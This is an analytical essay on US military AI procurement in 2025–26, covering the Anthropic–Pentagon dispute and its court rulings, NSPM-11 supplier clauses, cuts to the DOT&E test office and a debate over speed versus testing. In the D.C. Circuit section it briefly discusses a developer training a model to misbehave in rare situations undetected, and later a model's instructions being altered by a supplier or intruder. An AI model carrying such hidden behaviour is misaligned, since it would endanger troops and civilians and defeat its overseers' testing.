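A commercial licence often comes with a usage policy, which lists uses that customers agree to avoid. Anthropic loosened its policy for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

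For some time the department did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general rule, ordering in his AI strategy memo that "any lawful use" language go into every department contract for AI services.

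Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth on 24 February. By the company's undisputed account, Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

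At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract.

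OpenAI reached its own deal on the day of the deadline. The company says the signed agreement forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the wording as ultimately allowing anything the government considers legal. After a public backlash, the two sides agreed to add protections against surveillance, but they had not yet signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared in early March. The Pentagon had also offered Anthropic terms that used some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. The drafts may have been fairly close in wording. The remaining dispute was over whether a supplier could hold the government to a limit that the law did not impose.

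### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under that section in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and violated the statute.

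Her findings about the technology are directly relevant to what contracts need to cover. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence showed that a deployed model is static and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. To make any change, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

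The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. In the majority's view, Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

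The two rulings are partly compatible, because the definitions differ and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The majority was right that a developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and that no finite test would be certain to catch it. But this is true of every AI company that trains its own models, including those that replaced Anthropic, so it doesn't help the department tell a safe supplier from a dangerous one. Anthropic did differ in refusing a contract term, though a company that openly refuses a term before signing seems less likely to be planning secret sabotage than one that agrees to everything.

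Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts, not honest enforcement of contractual limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The tech industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, raises the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the law, as the majority reads it, a potentially coercive tool in federal procurement.

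Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August decision. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force.

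### Who should limit the use?

Voters can remove a president and a Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad arrangement, because an officer facing an attack can't wait for a company's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin paid too little attention to this kind of uncertainty. Contractors also build commercial models into larger systems, so one supplier's policy could limit a platform that several companies helped to make.

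Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about its product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet do such work reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer may well know such things before its customer does. "Lawful" is also a much lower standard than "reliable", since an attack can comply with every statute and still hit the wrong vehicle because of faulty software. Much of the protection against such errors is in Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite without asking Congress.

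The court's account of the emails includes no error rates for Claude in such a role, so outsiders can't check how unreliable it would have been. Anthropic's case on surveillance rested only partly on reliability. It said Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. That may be true, but it is a reason for Congress to change the law, and knowing its own model gives a company no special authority on the question. Anthropic was still free to decline the work, which neither Lin's ruling nor the government's lawyers disputed. The department could choose another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it move.

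Contracts for other equipment suggest a compromise. A helicopter manufacturer states a maximum load but does not claim the right to stop a commander from knowingly exceeding it in an emergency. A contract could likewise require an AI supplier to list the uses for which it has tested its model and those for which it considers the model unfit. If the department wanted to use the model in a way the supplier had not tested or had advised against, its own testers would first have to examine that use and a named official would have to sign for it. This arrangement would also fit the duty to warn in the *Boyle* case. The comparison with helicopters is imperfect, because the crew of an overloaded helicopter share the risk, whereas civilians may bear most of the risk of a bad targeting model. Some suppliers would still refuse to take part, and the department would have to buy elsewhere.

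### The NSPM-11 clause and the supplier's safety stop

The White House has chosen a stricter approach to suppliers. NSPM-11 calls for contract clauses meant to ensure that no company can disable or alter a military AI system without government approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the rule concerns whether a company "possesses the capability" to do this. A supplier may therefore have to remove a remote off switch rather than just promise not to use it.

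Consider how such a clause would work for a recogniser that the supplier runs on its own servers.

| Event | If the supplier can act alone | If it needs government approval |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier swaps in a cheaper model | Troops use a version that nobody tested | Testers can examine it first |
| The supplier objects to a lawful operation | It can cut off troops in the middle of it | The service continues |
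| A hacker takes over the supplier's update system | The hacker may be able to disable every copy | The hacker also has to get past the government's controls |
| The supplier discovers that the model marks ambulances as targets | It can switch the model off at once | The model keeps running until an official responds |

The clause makes the system more dependable in the first three cases but more dangerous in the last, and the danger grows the longer the official takes to answer. A better clause would require the supplier to report a serious fault within an hour, name a duty officer who can suspend the model at any time, and keep an older, tested version ready to replace it. It makes sense to give the government the final decision, because switching the software off might leave troops undefended without the supplier knowing. But the officer can only decide quickly if the contract already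 sets up the reporting line.

The clause would have taken very little away from Anthropic in the case of Claude on classified networks, because Anthropic could not switch the model off there. It matters more for models on a supplier's own cloud and for drones that have to contact the manufacturer to renew a licence. The D.C. Circuit worried about the influence a supplier has through training the next version, and no clause can remove that. The department can only test the new version and keep the old one until it is satisfied, which requires the right to approve updates.

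NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies may terminate for convenience or for default. The government can normally terminate for convenience whenever that suits it, and pays for the work already done. Termination for default can leave the supplier paying the extra cost of a replacement. It normally requires a failure to perform, so a company's opinions alone should not be enough.

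Crowell & Moring read the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the policies in question also require military AI to be reliable and controllable. So, read literally, the provision could also be used against a supplier that kept delivering models with serious undisclosed faults. Officials have not said publicly what counts as a pattern. Until they do, a supplier that repeatedly warns the department against using its model for a certain task can't be sure whether those warnings fulfil its duty to disclose or put its contract at risk.

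## How is the push for speed changing the checks?

Tests, reviews and contract terms only work if officials have the time and authority to apply them. Since early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House have issued orders meant to get weapons and software to troops sooner. Few abolish a safety requirement outright. More often they cut the staff who apply it, steer purchases to routes where it doesn't apply, leave less time for it, or give the decision to someone with a stronger interest in approval.

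### Fewer testers at DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, with at most one senior executive. His stated reasons, in the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office's senior executives went on leave immediately, and the department had seven days to send redundancy notices and end contractor support.

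Sources disagree about how many people the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, gave a starting figure of 126 civilian posts in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by Warren's office (2026). A June 2026 GAO audit probably has the most useful figures, because they cover several dates and break the posts down by team.

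| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By this count, the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts and has since regained a quarter of those. The cyber team is almost back to its old size, but the land warfare team, which would presumably oversee projects such as a new Army combat vehicle, has barely recovered.

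The cut left every legal requirement in place, so DOT&E must still approve operational test plans for major programmes and report the results. But Hegseth told the office to drop its non-statutory work, which matters a great deal for AI. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes. Without that requirement, an office that does only its statutory work is likely to stop overseeing prototypes and cheap drones before aircraft carriers.

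The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase oversight of them.

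The shorter list has not fully made up for the lost staff. DOT&E had about three listed programmes per civilian post before the cut, almost six just after it, and nearly four in January 2026. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, ones in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the data. Staff also have less space for secure work, which makes classified programmes harder to oversee.

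Rank is another problem. According to GAO, the office's senior executives used to deal with the military leaders of weapon programmes on "more equal standing", but their replacements are a grade lower. A tester who wants winter trials for a drone may now find it harder to persuade a general who wants to field it by autumn.

Staff told GAO that the changes raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. If a drone has a fault, fewer people will know about it without an independent DOT&E report. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E said it had continued to provide "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the cut as a signal that the department wanted to adopt AI much faster, without its long-established checks.

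### The 2027 budget and the missing reports

Congress did not go along with the cut in its 2026 budget. It provided $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, Capaccio reported in *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. Negotiators from both chambers expressed concern about the staff reductions and gave Hegseth two months from the bill's signing to submit a detailed report on them. By May 2026 the department had provided neither a justification nor the required analysis, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross.

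In April 2026 the administration requested much less funding for 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of research and testing budgets.

| | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Test and Evaluation account | $348.7 million | $336.1 million | $112.4 million |
| All research, development and testing | $143.3 billion | $210.4 billion | $343.7 billion |

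The request would cut the operational testing account by two-thirds while the department's total research and development budget grew by 63%. The account's share of that total would fall from about 0.16% to 0.03%. Little of the extra development money would go to independent oversight, although these percentages leave out much of the cost of testing because the services pay for many of their own trials from other budgets.

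The request may also conflict with section 904 of the 2026 NDAA, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross say the GAO audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement. Congress will decide the final amount for 2027. The Senate's version, described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, was still at the committee stage in November.

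DOT&E has also made its findings harder for the public to access. On 30 July 2026 it removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, which has put copies in its archive. The lists of programmes under oversight also became less accessible. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation from Hegseth. The law still requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of each report, so committee members should keep seeing the results. But journalists, and small suppliers hoping to learn from rivals' failures, can no longer rely on the official website.

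Congress may reverse some of this. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the 2027 NDAA on 8 December. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has one section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on regional test hubs and a test and evaluation repository. In an earlier House draft, the committee described the repository as a central record of government, university and commercial facilities that the services could use for testing. If the bill becomes law, programmes may find it easier to book a test site, but they will still need independent officials to judge the results.

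### Steering purchases to routes with fewer mandatory tests

In 2025 the department began to steer purchases away from the routes with the most formal checks. Hegseth's March memo did this for software, and President Trump's April executive order extended the approach across defence buying by favouring commercial products and flexible agreements. These changes repealed no test requirements, but they moved more purchases onto routes where Congress has not made an independent operational test a condition of production, so the amount of testing depends more on each programme's own plan.

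The preference for speed is reasonable for a lot of software. A team that releases an improved vehicle recogniser every month shouldn't have to wait years for one large test. But DOT&E's staff told GAO they worried the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO did not say it had found a programme doing so. A programme manager who chooses the middle tier only for its speed also ends up with fewer mandatory tests.

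The November 2025 acquisition overhaul mainly moved decisions to the services and to lower-ranking officials. The clearest example is the Army executive who now both delivers a system and declares it ready for troops. One person who can see the whole programme may decide faster and accept responsibility more clearly. But that person also has to weigh a missed delivery date against a fault that might never appear, and no separate official remains to catch a bad choice.

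Congress supports much of this. In the 2026 NDAA it adopted portfolio acquisition executives, higher thresholds for commercial purchases and rapid fielding offices, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*. A future defense secretary could quickly cancel Hegseth's memos but not these provisions. In the same act, Congress also ordered the department-wide framework for assessing AI models and protected DOT&E's budget request, so lawmakers seem to want both faster buying and strong testing.

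Better test policies could make that combination possible, but they have been slow to arrive. By August 2026 the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations on testing that GAO made in December 2025, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

The most direct pressure on AI testing comes from a strategy memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He told CDAO to arrange for the latest commercial models to be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier with a better-tested model that takes longer to deploy could therefore lose a contract partly because of the delay.

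Hegseth made "model objectivity" another primary criterion, but did not name reliability as one. He was mainly concerned with ideological bias, though a benchmark for truthful answers might also catch ordinary mistakes.

The 30-day deadline leaves much less time for testing, though it does not cancel any test. A cybersecurity authorisation alone usually takes longer than 30 days. Officials could meet the deadline safely if suppliers gave them each model well before its public release, or if one service accepted another's test results. Hegseth did order faster mutual recognition of cybersecurity authorisations. Officials could also meet the deadline by testing less, or by leaving the harder tests until soldiers were already using the model. If the department measured only the delivery date, it would count all of these approaches as equally successful.

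Hegseth also asked for the monthly progress reports to show speed. CDAO has to set metrics for "deployment velocity" and operational cycle time for seven flagship projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Future funding should depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Officials could count errors as part of that effect, but Hegseth did not ask for an error rate. A targeting tool that officers find convenient could score well on usage even if it often produced bad targets, especially if nobody checked the results of the strikes.

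In the strategy, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. He made no distinction between a program that recommends targets and one that drafts emails, for which the claim is easy to accept because a bad draft does little harm. He offered no evidence for either case. An official with doubts about a model now has a written instruction to lean towards deploying it, whatever the model is for.

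Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside slow contracting and restrictions on sharing data. He meant policies in these areas that inhibit "rapid experimentation and fielding", not all testing. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", overseen by the under secretary for research and engineering, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks".

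The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, but these include much of the testing for AI. It cannot waive the operational test that the law requires before full-rate production of a major weapon. It may be able to waive much of DOT&E's 2024 manual for AI-enabled systems, including the model card and the secret test set, because these are the department's own rules. The law requires little testing for a cheap drone, so a waiver could remove most of its formal testing.

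It is harder to say whether the board can waive the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which has its own procedure for waiving the senior review. Hegseth's memo neither mentions the directive nor exempts it from the board's general power. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the directive's own procedure still governs. The department could settle the question by stating that the board has no authority over the directive's reviews and tests. It could also publish a list of the board's waivers, which it had not done by early December.

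Some parts of the strategy could make systems safer. One flagship project, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve AI simulation, which testers badly need. Hegseth also told programme managers to require modular designs with documented interfaces, so that another firm can replace a component without the main contractor's help. The Army could then replace a bad recognition model without replacing the drone that uses it. In the same strategy, Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" contract language that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

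### New models from several vendors

Five months later, in NSPM-11, the White House gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their buying processes so they could bring in new models quickly from several vendors. The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

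This order shortens the buying process, and NSPM-11 removes some earlier checks. Small Wars Journal lists the Biden memorandum's "multi-layered pre-deployment review requirements" among the things NSPM-11 discarded. NSPM-11 kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties, which is partly why Horowitz saw more continuity than change. Both views are fair, but removing a required review takes away a chance for officials to stop a model before deployment, and a general statement of accountability usually matters only after something has gone wrong.

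Some of the lost reviews could return in another form. NSPM-11 calls for a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. That policy should follow the White House budget office's rules for other federal AI "where appropriate". The memorandum also orders a joint risk management strategy and the standard test methods that were due in October. Good methods would strengthen testing at every agency that used them.

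### New offices that buy and fight

Hegseth has also been changing who makes decisions about drones. In mid-2026 he created the portfolio manager for unmanned systems by memo, as Williams reported. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers normally held by the Army, Navy or Air Force. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that Hegseth promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units.

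US Special Operations Command already buys its own equipment. People who use a drone every day quickly learn what is wrong with it, and if they control the money, they can pay for a repair without persuading a distant office. Controlling the money would have helped the soldiers in Ukraine who struggled with the first Ghost drones.

The arrangement would work less well for faults that users don't notice. A crew sees when its drone crashes, but it may never learn that the drone hit a civilian truck. Four-star commanders who choose the weapon, pay for it and need it for next month's operation would also be under pressure to accept limited test results. Directive 3000.09 and any statutory tests would still apply to them. It is still unclear who would test the many drones that fall below the cost threshold and need no senior review.

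Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent. Nobody has publicly explained what testing duties would come with the buying powers it wants from Congress. Congress could require an independent test organisation as a condition of granting those powers, but it would lose that leverage if the Secretary delegated existing authority instead.

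### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The autumn 2026 rules on counter-drone weapons put pressure on individual reviewers. In a memo dated 28 September, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. He also ordered a single cybersecurity authorisation process to cut the wait from months to days or weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported that this faster route is for "tested, validated systems", so the memo keeps a testing condition. Officials still have to decide how much testing is enough.

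The memo also has one provision that should improve safety. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for weapon safety reviews. If the Navy finds that a jammer interferes with aircraft navigation, the Air Force can learn this before buying the same one. This partly addresses Courtney's complaint that the services do not reuse each other's evidence.

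In the corrected version of 5 November, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent. Such records could expose offices that delay requests for no good reason. But a denial may be right, particularly for weapons that troops will use at bases inside the United States, near homes and civilian aircraft. A reviewer who refuses a dangerous weapon must now report the refusal under a label that implies a mistake. The records would be fairer if they also included the risk of approving the weapon and the evidence for each risk.

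Hegseth also removed a line about a lawyer helping to coordinate a "fielding review". This change may be only administrative, since the same correction removed other references to that lawyer's post. Officials must still complete legal reviews and send them to the Pentagon's general counsel, now through the task force's legal adviser.

### Stricter rules for code written by AI

The September 2026 instruction on software is the clearest example of an order that both encourages speed and adds checks. The department wants its programmers to use AI to write code faster, but it classes the result as "unverified input", as Harper reported. The code must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers remain accountable for the code and need training in the mistakes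 AI typically makes.

Under this rule, an AI tool could rewrite the attack drone's abort function, but a person would have to approve the new version. The rule depends on somebody correctly identifying the critical functions. The approver also needs enough time to understand the change, and AI can write code much faster than people can read it. If a programme measured its reviewers by the number of changes they approved, they would soon be approving changes too quickly to check them properly, like the officers who approve targets in seconds.

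### Which safeguards have changed

These verdicts compare the checks in early December 2026 with those in early 2025. "Weakened" means that a check has fewer staff, less time, less independence or more ways around it. It does not necessarily mean that weapons have become less safe.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test before full-rate production of a major weapon | Unchanged | The statute still applies, and the new board cannot waive it | U.S. Code; Department of War |
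| DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests | Weakened | Civilian posts fell from 89 to 45 | GAO |
| Independent oversight beyond what the law requires | Weakened | The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 | GAO |
| DOT&E's funding for 2027 | Unknown | The administration requested a two-thirds cut, and Congress has not settled the amount | Department of War; Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Public access to test findings | Weakened | DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports | POGO |
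| The department's own rules for testing AI | Weakened | A board can waive non-statutory requirements | Department of War |
| Time to test new commercial models | Weakened | The target is deployment within 30 days of release | Department of War |
| Reviews required by the 2024 Biden memorandum | Weakened | NSPM-11 replaced them, and a new governance policy may restore some | Small Wars Journal |
| Standard methods for testing AI across agencies | Unknown | They were due in October and are not public | White House |
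| Reviews and tests under Directive 3000.09 | Unknown | The 2023 text stands, but the ordered rewrite is overdue | White House |
| Separate sign-off before Army equipment goes to troops | Weakened | The executive who delivers a system also decides whether it is ready | Edwards |
| Testing of drones bought by the Autonomous Warfare Command | Unknown | The command's buying powers are not settled | Vincent |
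| Freedom of reviewers to refuse a counter-drone weapon | Weakened | Each denial goes on record as a "risk of inaction" | Vincent |
| Sharing of counter-drone safety data | Strengthened | One task force collects hazard assessments for all the services | Vincent |
| Checks on code written by AI | Strengthened | A person must approve safety-critical changes | Harper |

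## Does faster buying make military AI less safe?

Many of the checks on military AI have weakened since early 2025. This makes the weapons more dangerous only if the earlier checks would have caught faults that nobody else catches in time. Critics of faster buying think this is often the case. Supporters answer that slow buying is dangerous too, because troops keep fighting with old software, or none, while officials wait for results.

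### The case against speed

Toh and Gledhill (2025), in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, give one of the fullest versions of the critics' argument. Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, and Gledhill studies Pentagon spending at the Stimson Center. They wrote against proposals in Congress to loosen the rules on price disclosure and testing. Their safety argument depends on four claims:

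1. Independent checks find faults that suppliers miss or play down.
2. Faster buying reduces those checks.
3. Nothing else replaces them.
4. The missed faults then reach users.

Toh and Gledhill's main example of missed faults is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, which the Army ordered from Microsoft in 2018 under an other transaction agreement worth $22 billion. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme had never defined how much user acceptance would count as success. A member of Congress said most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. By October 2025, the Army had spent $1.5 billion without selecting an effective prototype. The case shows the value of outside scrutiny, but the main loss was money, because soldiers' trials exposed the problem while the headset was still a prototype.

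Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute applies the argument to commercial language models. Commenting on the four prototype awards in July 2025, she said proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the department had taken. Based on public evaluation results, she thought the models would probably miss the thresholds for critical military work. She also pointed to xAI's Grok, which had just praised Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions. A supplier, or an enemy who breaks into the supplier's systems, can change what a model tells an officer in the same way, without retraining it.

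The best reply is that signing a prototype agreement does not put a model into combat, so testing can come after the award. Khlaaf accepts that some experiments and research projects may not need a full assessment. But within eight months American forces were using a model from one of the four companies in the war with Iran, which left little time for later testing. Her verdict on the 2025 models is weak evidence about the ones in use now, but her demand for independent evidence applies equally to both.

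Faster buying does not have to reduce checks, since a department could cut paperwork and hire more testers at the same time. The Pentagon has instead cut its test office while spending far more through flexible "other transaction agreements". According to Toh and Gledhill, awards under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. These figures don't measure how many of the agreements have weak tests.

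Toh and Gledhill also objected to a Senate proposal for an alternative test pathway that would rely heavily on industry's own tests and blur the line between developmental and operational testing. They are right to worry about suppliers evaluating their own products. Blurring the line between stages is less of a problem, because AI software needs testing throughout its life and government testers could still run some of the trials.

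Other checks partly replace those lost to faster buying. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 could provide some, but *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The Drone Dominance Program is a better example, because it makes suppliers compete before the department buys. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department plans to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of its second contest. A contest is a quick check, but it mainly shows which drones did best on the day, and a winner may still fail in conditions that the organisers did not test.

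Suppliers' own trials can't fill the whole gap either. Most commercial firms have no access to test areas with realistic battlefield conditions, according to *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025).

Supporters of faster buying say that users will notice the faults that reach them and suppliers will send a fix. This works for a drone that keeps crashing, but not for targeting errors that users never learn about.

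### The case for speed

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine, and they argue that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. They want American forces to experiment in their own training and exercises rather than send untested weapons into battle. After each mission, the forces would systematically analyze how the system behaved and where it failed. This is largely an argument for testing sooner, which most critics of faster buying could accept.

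A second argument is that slow processes deliver outdated software. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that even a policy on military AI can be out of date six months after officials write it. A recognition model that spends three years in approval may not have been trained on images of the enemy's newest vehicle. But a deadline can also lead the military to buy older technology. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that the Army declined to buy improved Switchblade drones for Replicator, a programme to field thousands of drones within two years, because switching would have caused delays. Old software also isn't always more dangerous, since crews have had time to learn its faults.

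Supporters also say that frequent small releases expose faults sooner. Before Replicator, the Pentagon field-tested 23 projects under an experimentation scheme and found nine mature enough to pass to the services, according to Hicks and Sherman (2026) in *Move Fast and Scale*. The department could therefore reject or rework the other 14 before spending heavily on them. But engineers learn from a release to troops only if somebody records what went wrong, and every new version can introduce new faults.

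Michael Horowitz argues that commanders already want reliable weapons. "A weapons system that isn't safe, that isn't predictable, doesn't work," he said in remarks carried by EMEA Tribune. This is a good reason to doubt that officers will knowingly accept a dangerous drone, but a weaker reason to think they can recognise one. According to The Wall Street Journal's sources, Navy officers pushed to buy hundreds of drone boats without clearly understanding their technical limits. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, the host concludes that the real danger is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

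The strongest argument for speed is that in a war, troops may die each month for lack of a tool that is still waiting to be tested. In peacetime the harm from delay is harder to measure, because it depends on whether a war comes and how much the tool would help. Some people expect AI to help enormously. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has compared its effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, as Steckler (2026) notes. If Schmidt is right, falling behind would be very dangerous, but so would an accident, so his comparison isn't enough to decide how much testing to skip.

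### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan

The favourite success story of people who want faster buying is the mine-resistant vehicle known as the MRAP, which has nothing to do with AI. In February 2005 Marine commanders asked urgently for vehicles that could protect crews from roadside bombs. The Marine Corps first chose Humvees with extra armour, and took 21 months to sign a contract for MRAPs and order the first 144. After that the programme moved very fast. GAO told Congress in 2009 that the first deliveries came three months after the order and that factories had built 6,935 vehicles by March 2008.

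Conventional policy would have required full testing before fielding, but the department ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began and thousands more before it ended. It still tested the vehicles. DOT&E approved the test plan, and the Marine Corps bought four vehicles from each of nine firms for early blast and driving trials. One firm could not deliver its vehicles in time and another's fell short of the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps ended both contracts. Later orders depended on increasingly demanding tests.

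Hicks and Sherman estimate that casualties were about 75% lower among troops in MRAPs than among those in Humvees. Differences in missions could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. But the MRAPs had problems with reliability, handling and safety, which led to design changes and repairs after production. They drove so poorly off-road that the department had to buy another version for Afghanistan.

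This risk was reasonable because testers checked early whether the hull would protect the crew, and left much of the work on endurance and electronics for later. A crew may not survive if a mine splits the hull open, but they can live with a vehicle that handles badly.

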